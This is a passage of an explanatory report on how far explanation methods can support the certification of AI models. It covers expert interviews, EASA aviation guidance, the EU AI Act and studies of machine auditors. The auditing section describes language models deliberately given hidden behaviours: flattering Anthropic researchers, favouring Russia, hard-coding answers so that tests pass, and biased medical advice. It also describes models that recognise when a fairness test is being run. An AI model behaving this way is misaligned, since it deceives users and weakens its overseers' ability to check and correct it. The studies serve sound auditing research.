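| **Low to medium** | 0 | 3 |
| **Medium** | 4 | 4 |
| **Medium to high** | 1 | 0 |

All six participants with expectations below medium are among the ten who don't research explanations. The researchers may know better what the methods can do, or people may tend to think well of their own field. The ratings are also less reliable because the interview guide doesn't include a question about expectation levels, so Fresz and colleagues presumably assigned them from what participants said. Of the six participants with the highest score for certification expertise, three had medium expectations and three had lower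 ones.

The most hopeful participant, one of the two with the least certification expertise, thought the methods were already good because of their theoretical guarantees, especially those of Integrated Gradients. That is a weak reason, since Bilodeau and colleagues had proved that such methods can be no better than guessing at detecting a spurious feature. The other 14 thought the methods were not yet good enough, or that they could never give a true explanation.

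### Finding a fault and ruling one out

The experts' success stories came mostly from development. Explanations had exposed errors in an image model and bias in a text model. In a third project, they revealed new clusters in the data, which subject specialists found sensible. The paper's summary includes no project in which an assessor approved or refused a product because of an explanation.

Fresz and colleagues report that experts disagreed about how useful explanations are in certification. Some expected them to matter little, because certifiers have other tools, such as minimum performance scores, and because an explanation of a complex model becomes too intricate to help or leaves too much out. Others argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a method that finds defects belongs in it, even if its quality can't be quantified. This second group was larger; by the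 paper's summary, 12 of the 15 experts called explanations a helpful asset, a few of them with conditions. But they often added that explanations would be a small part of the evidence, alongside testing and formal verification, and that certification would still need human inspectors.

The two views can be reconciled, because a method can be good at revealing faults and poor at ruling them out. Suppose that one model in ten is defective, and that the explanations look suspicious for 40 per cent of defective models and 5 per cent of sound ones. A suspicious explanation then raises the chance of a defect from 10 to 47 per cent, which is enough to justify a developer's investigation. An explanation that looks fine, which is what a certifier would have to rely on to approve the model, lowers the chance only to 6.6 per cent.

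At least one standard gives explanations a formal role. Fresz and colleagues report that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data or on artefacts. A manufacturer can make this analysis a pass-or-fail item when validating the model, which is close to a certification task.

### Evidence that may be wrong

Two of the experts who knew the most about certification pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but assume the evidence is true of the product and have no process for checking it. Dishonest companies could always exploit this by forging test reports. Heat maps extend the problem to honest companies, which know whether they ran a test but may not know whether a heat map is right.

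Fresz and colleagues ask who should be responsible in that case. Manufacturers can hardly guarantee that explanations from current methods are correct. Certifiers could examine how the manufacturer produced the explanations, but they would need to know a great deal about AI, especially explanation methods. They would also have to deal with the disagreement between methods that Bordt and colleagues found. Many interviewees used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, although they knew the criticisms of it and doubted its reliability.

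Another expert named two assumptions that certifiers of ordinary software have long relied on. The first is that a test result holds for similar cases, so software that handles an altitude of 3,000 metres correctly will also handle 3,010. The second is that a competent programmer wrote the code and avoided mistakes that make software fail seemingly at random. Neither assumption is safe for a model that learned its own rule. This objection weakens ordinary testing at least as much as it weakens explanations, so it gives little reason to prefer test scores.

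The broadest doubt came from a participant with a background in neuroscience, who thought that explanation methods can at best justify an output after the fact, as people do with their intuitive decisions. On this view, the only true explanation would be the whole calculation from input to output, which is far too long for anyone to follow. Fresz and colleagues reply that a summary of the calculation could still be correct, for example if it described the concepts the model uses.

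Projects had also failed for more ordinary reasons. Some explanations were too complicated for their intended readers, or the specialists had no time to look at them. Some methods gave a different result on each run. Several experts had trouble with time series, such as sensor readings. One had tested methods that could not detect patterns in the frequency of a signal, which would be a serious gap when certifying a model that detects worn bearings by sound.

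### What they would rather rely on

The experts expected other methods to matter more for certification than explanations. Some wanted formal verification, which proves that a model has a stated property, for example that no small change in brightness alters its answer. Formal verification is hard to apply to neural networks of realistic size, and a proof covers only the property someone wrote down. The robot experiments showed that people are bad at checking such written properties. Other experts hoped for reliable estimates of a model's uncertainty, or for AI systems that examine other AI systems. Some supported simple models that people can read directly, and a few thought AI should not be used in high-risk applications at all.

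The interviewees repeatedly asked for clear requirements, such as specific metrics, so that companies would know what to aim for. Yet almost all of them thought nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies. Some of the guidance they wanted arrived in September 2025, when the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) published a technical specification that describes methods for meeting different people's needs for explanation. It might not satisfy two of the interviewees, who considered explainability a social question that technical committees are poorly equipped to settle.

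One expert suspected that the whole approach to certification would have to change. Certifiers now hold a product to fixed limits, but for AI they might have to ask whether using it would lead to fewer deaths and injuries than not using it. An assessor who worked that way would need accident figures much more than explanations.

Interviews are good for uncovering things like the unchecked assumption that evidence is correct, which no experiment with dog pictures would have revealed. They can't show how often explanations lead to the right verdict, because a developer remembers the error that a heat map exposed but can't count the errors it missed. Fresz and colleagues argue that more interviews with similar people would have added little, because opinions had converged on two positions. They may be right, but the interviewees came from one network in three neighbouring countries and could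 easily agree with each other more than the profession does.

### What the aviation regulator asks for

Aviation offers a worked example of the role the larger camp had in mind. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment. In March 2024 it published the second issue of a concept paper for companies seeking approval for systems that use machine learning. The paper is guidance and not yet law, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

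EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at the right time. The suitable level of detail depends on the reader. For an assistant that recommends where to divert a flight, one of the paper's examples, the developer needs to find the conditions in which it performs badly, the certification authority needs to understand its limits, and an accident investigator needs to reconstruct what it did. EASA groups these three together because they all want detail about the model's inner workings. The pilot needs a much shorter explanation, perhaps only that the nearer airport has fog.

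Pilots don't always need an explanation. If a system only improves the display of nearby traffic, their job doesn't change, so the existing rules for cockpit design are enough. They do need one from a system that recommends diversions, because they have to decide whether to follow its recommendation. EASA treats explanations as one of many influences on the pilot's trust and doesn't assume that they should raise it. For example, an explanation that warns of a malfunction won't raise the pilot's trust in the system.

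The paper sets nine objectives for developers, assessors and investigators. Three concern explanations in the sense of this report. These require the applicant (the company seeking approval) to list the people who need explanations and their expertise, work out what each group needs, and document the methods that will provide it. The paper mentions saliency maps and local approximation (the family of methods that includes LIME) only as examples, and it sets no score that an explanation must reach. The other six objectives cover confidence estimates, monitoring during operation and data recording.

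At a minimum, explanations should help clarify how inputs relate to outputs, detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. The last aim is very ambitious, because the studies by Adebayo and colleagues give little reason to think that a clean saliency map rules out unknown faults.

### Explanations beside the other evidence

EASA calls explanations impractical unless there is already confidence in the model's performance, so it does not expect them to make up for weak evidence elsewhere. That confidence has to come from learning assurance, EASA's term for planned, systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required on new data and under foreseeable disturbances. For instance, the developers have to show that their data are correct and represent the conditions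 in which the system will operate.

The guidance also refers to generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can be on new cases than on the cases already examined. A simple bound applies to n test cases that played no part in training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Suppose a runway detector gets 2 per cent of 10,000 test images wrong. With δ set at 0.01, its true error rate is at most about 3.5 per cent. No explanation in the earlier experiments came with a guarantee like this. But the bound holds only if the test images are a random sample of the images the aircraft will encounter, and a change of season or camera could break that condition.

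EASA's guidance therefore has applicants specify the conditions in which the model may operate and build in a monitor that checks whether the model's inputs stay within them. In the bridge example, no backup sensor was active during testing, so such a monitor could have raised an alarm as soon as one came on, without anyone having to inspect the model's weights.

If nobody can understand a model's inner workings well enough, the framework requires applicants to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. EASA also limits how much can depend on the model. Aviation engineers grade components from level A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety. At first, EASA will not accept models trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) at level A or B. For models trained on unlabelled data, it excludes level C too. It will reconsider these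 limits as it gains experience. A supplier therefore can't use persuasive explanations to get a neural network into the most critical functions, although the comparison with structural inspection might suggest that looking inside a model should allow it a larger role.

### Aviation rules in 2026

EASA is still turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025, it published its first formal proposal, a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the final decision on these specifications for 2027. EASA also planned to consult in 2026 on changes to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

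In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to systems that operate with a remote human or no human, and to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

For a conference of aviation directors in September, EASA (2026) drew up questions that national authorities could put to applicants. The questions about safety evidence cover how the company chose its data, how it verified the model, and whether its tests included abnormal conditions. The word "explanations" appears once, alongside alerts and training, in a question about the human operator's role. The paper lists transparency and explainability as one of four themes that authorities should consider together rather than as separate checklists.

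### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. By the European Commission's timeline, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

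The 2028 date does not apply to aircraft. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the date is for products in section A of the Act's first annex, and aviation is in section B. Article 108 of the Act instead amends aviation law so that EASA's rules must take the high-risk requirements into account. The amended article has applied since 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

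As adopted in 2024, Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy and limitations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly. These requirements are closer to what EASA wants for the pilot than to what it wants for the assessor. Fresz and colleagues told their participants that the Act requires "sufficient" explainability, which is broader than what Article 13 requires. Some of the experts' pessimism about measuring explainability may therefore be about a requirement that isn't quite in the Act.

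The AI Act doesn't specify how much transparency is enough. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a think-tank report, says useful general criteria are hard to write because the systems and their uses vary so much. It suggests setting the main categories of information for everyone and adding more specific requirements where needed.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. In the 2024 text, providers of most stand-alone systems do this check themselves by comparing their quality management and technical documentation with the requirements. For regulated products such as medical devices, the check is part of the existing approval procedure. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside body, which examines the documentation and runs its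 own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can ask for access to the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. A provider may include explanations in its documentation, but none of these provisions makes approval depend on how an assessor interprets them.

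## Giving the task to machine auditors

Some of the experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed hoped that AI systems would help examine other AI systems. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested this idea by planting defects in models, as Adebayo and colleagues had done in their dog and X-ray studies, but they had a language model look for the defects instead of people. A language model can repeat an audit many times and starts each one without knowing the answer. Human auditors are scarcer, and once they know which defect a model has, researchers can't test them on it again.

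### Fifty-six models with a hidden behaviour

The largest of these studies, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely disclose their behaviour when asked about it directly.

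The auditor was a language model agent (Claude Haiku 4.5) that chose its own next step. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model under audit, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. At the end it submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess captured that behaviour. Each model was audited 16 times in each configuration, for a total of more than 11,600 audits. The table shows some of the results.

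| Extra tool | What the auditor gets | Success |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| **Bulk text completion** | Continuations of raw text, such as the opening of a memo | 58.0% |
| **Bulk user sampling** | Messages the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| **Bulk prefilling** | Answers whose first words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| **Petri summaries** | Summaries of 50 conversations held by another auditing program | 30.9% |
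| **Honesty steering** | Answers given while the tool pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three bulk tools only sample outputs. A helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the auditor reads all the results. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than conversation.

Five tools, including honesty steering, read or changed the model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to an output. Some of these tools produce explanations in the usual sense. For example, a sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into features with labels such as "AI governance". The five tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but on the models most resistant to disclosing their behaviour, average success was almost four points lower with the tools than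 with conversation alone.

Explanations did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor identified this in one of 16 runs by conversation, in eight with the sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that describes activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two bulk sampling tools, so it didn't need access to the model's internals.

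### Good evidence that the auditor fails to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also asked a language model that knew the hidden behaviour whether each tool's output would help an auditor who didn't. Some tools produced good evidence but did not improve the auditor's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the reason is that the auditor never used the basic text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted the auditor. Under honesty steering, models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor spent its time investigating those faults. Auditors that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as auditors without them.

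In other runs the auditor had the right evidence and misread it. One model was trained to write code that passes tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder features listed for it concerned input and output formats in programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another model becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described this behavior, but the auditor attributed it to sycophancy.

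Human judges have a similar problem. At least one student named the snow in the wolf pictures but still trusted the model. Showing that an explanation contains a defect is therefore not enough to show that a judge will find it and refuse the model. A similar remedy may help both kinds of judge, since the machine auditor did better when a helper chose the prompts, and people in the newsgroup experiment did much better when a procedure chose the documents.

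The parallel has limits. The dog testers had to open the heat maps, but a certifier at work can skip them, and Fresz and colleagues' interviewees described specialists who had no time to look at explanations. Sheshadri and colleagues also think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and there is no particular reason to expect the same of people.

### Auditing stroke models by queries

In November, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reported a blinded test that included sound models. Liu and Yang trained eight models of four kinds, from logistic regression to neural networks, on data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. Half predicted death within six months, and the other half predicted death or dependency.

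They then made 24 flawed copies by adding a term δ to the model's output f, which is the logarithm of the odds of a bad outcome:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x).

Each copy had one of three flaws:

- **An underestimated subgroup.** δ is −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as being over 75 and having an irregular heartbeat. A predicted risk of 50 per cent falls to 27 per cent.
- **A reversed risk factor.** δ(x) = −2(f(x) − f(x₀)), where x₀ is the same patient with the factor set to a reference value. It follows that f′(x) − f(x₀) = −(f(x) − f(x₀)), so a factor that used to raise the log-odds by 0.7 now lowers them by 0.7.
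- **An implausible step.** The log-odds jump up or down by 1 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could enter any patient data it chose and see the predictions, but not the model's weights. Its instructions described the three kinds of problem to report and explicitly allowed an empty list, but did not mention planted flaws. It audited each of the 32 models three times.

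The machine auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 per cent. All three failures were on one model, which had the weakest of the reversed factors. Because runs on the same model always gave the same result, the 72 runs count as only 24 independent ones, and the 95 per cent interval is 80 to 99 per cent.

An ordinary audit script with no language model found all 24 flaws. The script had an advantage because Liu and Yang wrote it for these three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors, which the language model had to supply from its own knowledge. In their earlier study of simulated networks, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), language models also performed about as well as well-designed scripts, and they did as well by querying the networks as they did with access to the weights. A language model ought to be most useful for finding flaws that nobody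 thought to write a script for, but the stroke test did not include any.

The auditor did much worse on sound models, listing at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs. It listed an average of 17.3 problems per run on sound models and 10.0 on flawed ones. A hospital that refused every model with a listed problem would have refused at least 96 per cent of the flawed models and 88 per cent of the sound ones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6, lower than the 0.86 for the radiology residents who judged chest X-rays.

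That rule is unfairly strict, because many of the reports were true. Liu and Yang's program could check 1,089 reports against the models, and 60 per cent failed. But most of the failures described real steps or other effects that were smaller than the check required, and only 15 per cent of the checkable reports matched nothing the program could find. Two kinds of model are built to predict in steps, and the auditor listed around 20 problems per run for them, compared with 1.5 for logistic regression. "Sound" here means only that a model has no planted flaw, so a careful doctor might object to some of these steps too. A hospital that ignored small effects would probably be better at telling flawed models from sound ones, since the planted flaws were large.

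The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but the order of the list helped less than that figure suggests. Lists for sound models also had a first item, and in 11 of those 21 runs the program could not find that first problem in the model. Liu and Yang recommend that a program check each reported problem before a person reads it.

The auditor also wrote its own explanation of each model, as a formula that imitates the model's predictions. These formulas accounted for 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs, slightly more than an analyst's did (95.9 per cent). But they had a median of 128 terms, three times as many as the analyst's, and Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not understand one at a glance.

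### Naming a defect and deciding whether there is one

A certifier has to decide whether a model has a serious defect. AuditBench set an easier task in one respect, because its instructions told the auditor that a planted behaviour existed and to keep searching. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the results give no false-alarm rate.

Allowing ten guesses makes the success rates look even better. If the guesses were independent and equally likely to be right, each would need only a 4.3 per cent chance of being right to produce the 35.5 per cent success rate, and 8.3 per cent to produce the 58 per cent rate. Real guesses vary in quality, but nine wrong accusations and one right one still count as a success. This scoring is reasonable for comparing tools, which was the study's purpose, but it is a poor guide to whether a certifier should believe an accusation.

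*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) worded its task more like certification. The auditor was told that a medical language model might or might not be biased, and had to give a verdict of biased, clean or inconclusive. But all 163 models in the audit had a planted bias, so the study did not test whether the auditor could recognise an unbiased model. Some models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, others aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. The score, from 1 to 5, measured how well the auditor described the bias.

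The study's medical models wrote out their reasoning, which mentioned the patient's race in 79 per cent of the answers that showed race bias, but mentioned age in only 9 per cent of those that showed age bias. The auditor described the race bias best and the age bias worst. Honesty steering made one age-biased model mention lithium, a drug that was not in the case, and in one run the auditor used its whole budget investigating a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium. It never tested the effect of the patient's age in any of the steered runs on that model, and its score fell from 3.11 to 1.00. Auditors without tools like steering used an average of 3.4 of their 15 turns, so they may have stopped too early, like the people who approved a robot's rules after finding one winning plan.

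A test of whether an auditor can tell if a defect exists must include models without defects and limit false alarms, as *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) does. Its auditor had to distinguish models retrained for harmful purposes from models retrained harmlessly. With a full set of tools, including access to the training data, it detected 56.2 per cent of the harmful models at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. When no false alarms were allowed, it detected only 6.2 per cent with the same tools, but 45.3 per cent with a smaller set. Which tools are best therefore depends on how many false alarms a certifier can accept, and AuditBench's ranking can't take that into account.

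Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can be too high when defects are rare. If one model in 100 is harmful, and an auditor detects 56.2 per cent of harmful models but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, only 36 per cent of the models it flags will be harmful.

Repeating an audit doesn't solve this if a single accusation is enough to refuse a model. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta in small language models. In about a quarter of audits, the auditor reported a bias towards nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If a sound model provoked the same false report at the same rate, ten audits would have a 94 per cent chance of producing it at least once. Talaei and colleagues instead count how often independent audits recover the same preference. That is safer, but it would not remove an error that the audits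 share. One of AuditBench's prompts gives a bias towards nuclear energy as an example of a well-worded finding, so the idea may have come from similar instructions.

The true answer can also be less certain than the scoring assumes. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model. An auditor that approved one of the other six might be right in practice and still get no credit. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, a bug in the training data caused some models to continue past the end of an answer and write the user's next message. This was a real defect, but the scoring did not count it because nobody had planted it. The team later repaired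 the models and repeated the experiments.

### What the results say about people

The stroke audit shows that queries alone can expose large flaws in a clinical model, but a doctor with the same access might not find them. The machine auditor wrote and ran its own code, typically a dozen times in 16 minutes, while most participants in the human experiments looked at a few pictures or rules. A machine's failure also doesn't show that a person would fail, since a person might have recognised the programming-contest features at once.

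Researchers have also tested whether language models can stand in for human participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five earlier studies of explanations so that 14 language models could take part, and compared how people and models ranked the explanations. The average correlation was 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings. But three of the studies had only three conditions, and a random ranking of three conditions has a 50% chance of a correlation of 0.5 or higher. The film-recommendation study had six conditions and an average correlation of 0.76, which is stronger evidence.

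None of the five was a certification task, and certification needs more than a ranking. A hospital needs to know how often its certifiers approve defective models, but *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) finds that language models can reproduce the direction of an effect on people but not reliably its size. Kenny and colleagues also left part of one study out of their main results because the language models did the task so well unaided that explanations could hardly improve their performance. The same could easily happen in certification. If a machine auditor finds a flaw without a heat map, its success doesn't show whether the heat map would help a person who can't find the flaw alone.

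People and machines can also work together. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in a generative AI system, with and without an AI assistant that suggested scenarios. The average share of successful attempts rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent with the assistant. Thirty people improved, six did worse, and the other 35 provoked no failures either way.

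## What makes a certification task valid

In 2026, machine auditors examined dozens of models, while people in most earlier experiments judged one to four. The studies also differ in whether the judges gave a verdict, how the researchers knew the right answer, and what the judges had been told about possible faults. The table compares ten of these studies. A "no" in the warnings column means the researchers didn't tell the judges what kind of fault to look for.

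| Task and year | Judges | Distinct models | Evidence | Verdict | Source of truth | Warned about the fault? | Sound models? | Group without explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newsgroups, 2016** | 400 online workers | 2 | Six texts with influential words | Which of two is better | Accuracy on new web pages | No | One better than the other | No |
| **Wolves, 2016** | 27 graduate students | 1 | Ten photographs, then heat maps | Trust or not | Planted defect | No | No | No, but a first look without heat maps |
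| **Bail, 2019** | 41 law students | 1 | One of four rule lists | Deploy or not | Opinion of those who read the real rules | No | No | No |
| **Ages, 2020** | 1,058 online workers | 1 | Predictions and heat maps | None, only an age guess | True age | No | Only a sound one | Yes |
| **Dogs, 2020** | 54, mostly students and university staff | 4 | Breed names and heat maps | Rating from 1 to 5 | Planted defects | No | Yes | No |
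| **Chest X-rays, 2021** | 7 radiology residents, 1 medical student | 1 | Diagnoses, heat maps, some examples | Certify or not for similar images | Diagnosis of the image shown | No | Model right on half the images | No |
| **Dogs, 2022** | 200, about half with machine-learning experience | 2 kinds | Breed names and one of three explanations | Rating from 1 to 5 | Planted signals | Some of them | Yes | Yes |
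| **Robot rules, 2023** | 62, of whom 13 knew the field | 60 rule sets | Rules and a map | Valid, can lose, or impossible | Logic | Yes | Half were valid | Does not apply |
| **AuditBench, 2026** | 1 language model, over 11,600 runs | 56 | Conversation, usually with a tool | Up to ten guesses | Planted behaviours | Only that one existed | No | Yes |
| **Stroke, 2026** | 1 language model, 96 runs | 32 | Answers to its own queries | List of problems | Planted flaws | Three general kinds | 8 | Does not apply |

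Only the robot experiment had both many judges and many things to judge, but its participants judged written rules, not trained models. Of the other experiments with people, the 2022 dog study has the strongest design, with sound and defective models, blinded and forewarned judges, and a control condition, but it had only two kinds of model. The stroke audit had far more, but a single language model did all the auditing, and another auditor might do better or worse.

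### When the response is not a verdict

A certifier has to approve or refuse, but the judges in the age trial and AuditBench did not have to make that decision. A rating is closer to a verdict but still ambiguous, because a 3 out of 5 may mean "I can't tell" from one person and "not yet" from another.

Researchers have not agreed on what to measure instead. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarises a 2025 seminar on evaluating explanations, where Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. For audits, the participants recommend measuring how well the auditor understands the system, whether the explanations are faithful and stable, how many cases the explanations cover, and how much the auditor reports trusting the system.

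That list omits the accuracy of the auditor's verdict. An auditor could understand a hiring model perfectly, have a faithful explanation for every applicant, and still approve a model that should not be deployed. The seminar's worked example has the same gap. In it, people in the roles of job applicants, hiring managers and others would look at explanations of a hiring system and answer a questionnaire, partly about how fair the system seems. Unless the researchers include systems they know to be unfair, they can't tell whose impression was right.

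These softer measures are worth collecting mainly because they help to show why a verdict went wrong. In the wolf experiment, more students named the snow than withdrew their trust, which a yes-or-no verdict alone would not have revealed. Ratings also contain more information than a single decision. A researcher can apply each possible cut-off (approve at 2 or above, at 3 or above, and so on) and count how many sound and defective models would pass. This separates people's ability to tell the models apart from their strictness, but it requires the individual ratings, because medians discard most of the information in them. So there is a good case for asking for a verdict first, then a rating and reasons.

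The wording of the follow-up questions matters too. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five language models for bias with applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the applicant's name. They disguised some comparisons by mixing applications of different quality, then asked the models what the requests had been for. Given a list of possible answers, the models called 70 per cent of the disguised comparisons fairness tests, but they gave the same answer for 74 per cent of placebo requests, which compared no demographic groups. When asked to answer in their own words, they identified only 2 per cent of the disguised comparisons as fairness tests.

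A list of answers may give people hints in the same way. In the 2020 dog study, Adebayo and colleagues let testers choose among four ready-made reasons or write their own. Some of the ready-made reasons mentioned the heat map, so a tester who hadn't thought about the map might still tick one of those. The wolf experimenters asked an open question and had three people score the replies, which takes more work but doesn't suggest an answer.

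### Defects that are too clean

Experimenters tend to plant faults that leave no doubt about the right verdict. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues scrambled all the training labels of one dog model, and in 2022 they counted a model as spurious only if adding the signal nearly always changed its answer. A natural fault could be much weaker. For instance, a hospital's model might read the bones in most X-rays and use the tag only when the picture is blurred. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* warns that results from current tests may not transfer to real situations, and proposes a shared collection of carefully designed datasets and faulty models.

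Researchers can't score a verdict without knowing the truth, and planting a fault is the surest way to know it. A clean defect also makes a failure to notice it more informative, because people who overlook a model that depends entirely on a hospital tag will probably not notice one that depends on it a little. Success with a clean defect gives much less reassurance. People who miss a planted defect might still catch a natural one, because a natural fault may produce visible mistakes, while the spurious dog model named nearly every breed correctly.

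A test can be too tightly controlled to be informative. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave language models four copies of one application under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Asked to describe the hobby and neighbourhood comparisons in their own words, the models called them fairness or bias tests 89 per cent of the time. The ties therefore can't show whether the models were impartial, had recognised the test, or had no reason to rank otherwise identical applications differently.

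Planting faults of several sizes is better than planting none, because it shows how small a fault the method can detect. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to rankings of emergency patients and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions at 0.48, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.62. It estimated a gap of 0.10 at 0.08, but the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the analysis couldn't distinguish that gap from zero. The method was reliable for gaps of 0.25 or more, but the disparity they wanted to check, reported in an earlier study, was only 0.067. Without the planted gaps, a reader could easily have taken a null result in those rankings as evidence against the bias, when the method couldn't detect a bias that small.

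### Cases in which the defect never appears

A judge can't notice a fault that leaves no trace in the cases on display. If a share p of cases reveal it and the judge sees n cases drawn at random, the chance that at least one of them reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault is visible in 1 per cent of cases, a judge who examines 20 cases has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, of seeing it at least once. For a 95 per cent chance, the judge needs 299 cases. These figures assume that the judge always recognises the fault when it appears. A judge who overlooks it half the time needs 598 cases for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

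Few people would read 299 heat maps carefully. Part of the problem is that most judges in the table received explanations of single cases but had to judge the whole model. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Interpretability requirements* similarly distinguishes end-users, who need explanations of individual decisions, from developers, who generally need to understand the model as a whole. Certifiers share the developers' need. Stumpf and colleagues also consider explanations of the whole system the most helpful for audits, but note that an explanation of a single case can reveal that something is wrong.

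The cases don't have to be a random sample, however. A selection method that raised the share of revealing cases from 1 to 10 per cent would cut the number needed from 299 to 29. In an experiment, the selection must follow a rule that doesn't depend on the planted fault. If the researcher picks the cases by hand, knowing that the fault is a hospital tag, the results will partly reflect knowledge that a real certifier wouldn't have.

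### How rare the defects are

A hospital needs to know what share of all the models are defective, as well as the judge's error rates, to work out how many of its approved models will be defective. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are defective, and that a judge approves 90 per cent of the sound models and 30 per cent of the defective ones. The judge approves 810 sound models and 30 defective ones, so about 3.6 per cent of the approved models are defective, compared with 10 per cent if the hospital approved everything. However, 90 of the 160 models the judge refuses are sound.

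In an experiment where half of 1,000 models are defective, the same judge approves 450 sound models and 150 defective ones, so 25 per cent of the approved models are defective. This share depends on the mix of models even when the judge and the explanations stay the same, so a share measured in an experiment does not directly apply to a hospital with a different mix.

Researchers have good reason to use an even mix of sound and faulty models, because they learn the most about both kinds of error from a fixed number of verdicts. They can then apply the two error rates to whatever mix a hospital expects, as in the example. This fails if judges change their behaviour when faults become rare. For example, someone who has approved 50 sound models in a row may stop looking closely.

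Stumpf and colleagues recommend a more realistic mix for a different task, in which doctors correct a model that classifies tumours. They suggest that the model make about three mistakes among 20 images, because many more could quickly destroy participants' trust. This may keep participants' attitudes realistic, but three mistakes are too few to establish how well each person catches them.

### Many people and few models

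Hundreds of participants support fairly precise claims about how people respond to a particular model. They say much less about how people respond to defective models in general, because some defects are easier to see than others. Let s be the spread in detection rates between defective models, and t the spread between judges. Leaving aside the luck in individual verdicts, the standard error of the average detection rate is roughly

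√(s²/M + t²/J),

where M is the number of models and J the number of judges. If both spreads are 20 percentage points, an experiment with one model and 1,000 judges still has an error of about 20 points. With 25 models and 25 judges, it falls to about 6. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge this limit in their own work: they sent 40,726 requests, but to only five models, so their averages describe those five and not language models in general.

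A perfect score on a few models is weak evidence of a high detection rate. Suppose that judges detect all five defective models in a study. If the true detection rate is L, the chance of five detections in a row is L⁵. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives L = 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.55. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the detection rate is therefore 55 per cent, and a method that misses almost half of all defective models could still detect all five one time in twenty. To raise the lower bound to 90 per cent, the judges would need to detect 29 out of 29. The ordinary audit script that found all 24 flaws in the stroke models has a lower bound of 88 per cent. Even that bound assumes that the flawed models were independent, although they were altered copies of only eight originals.

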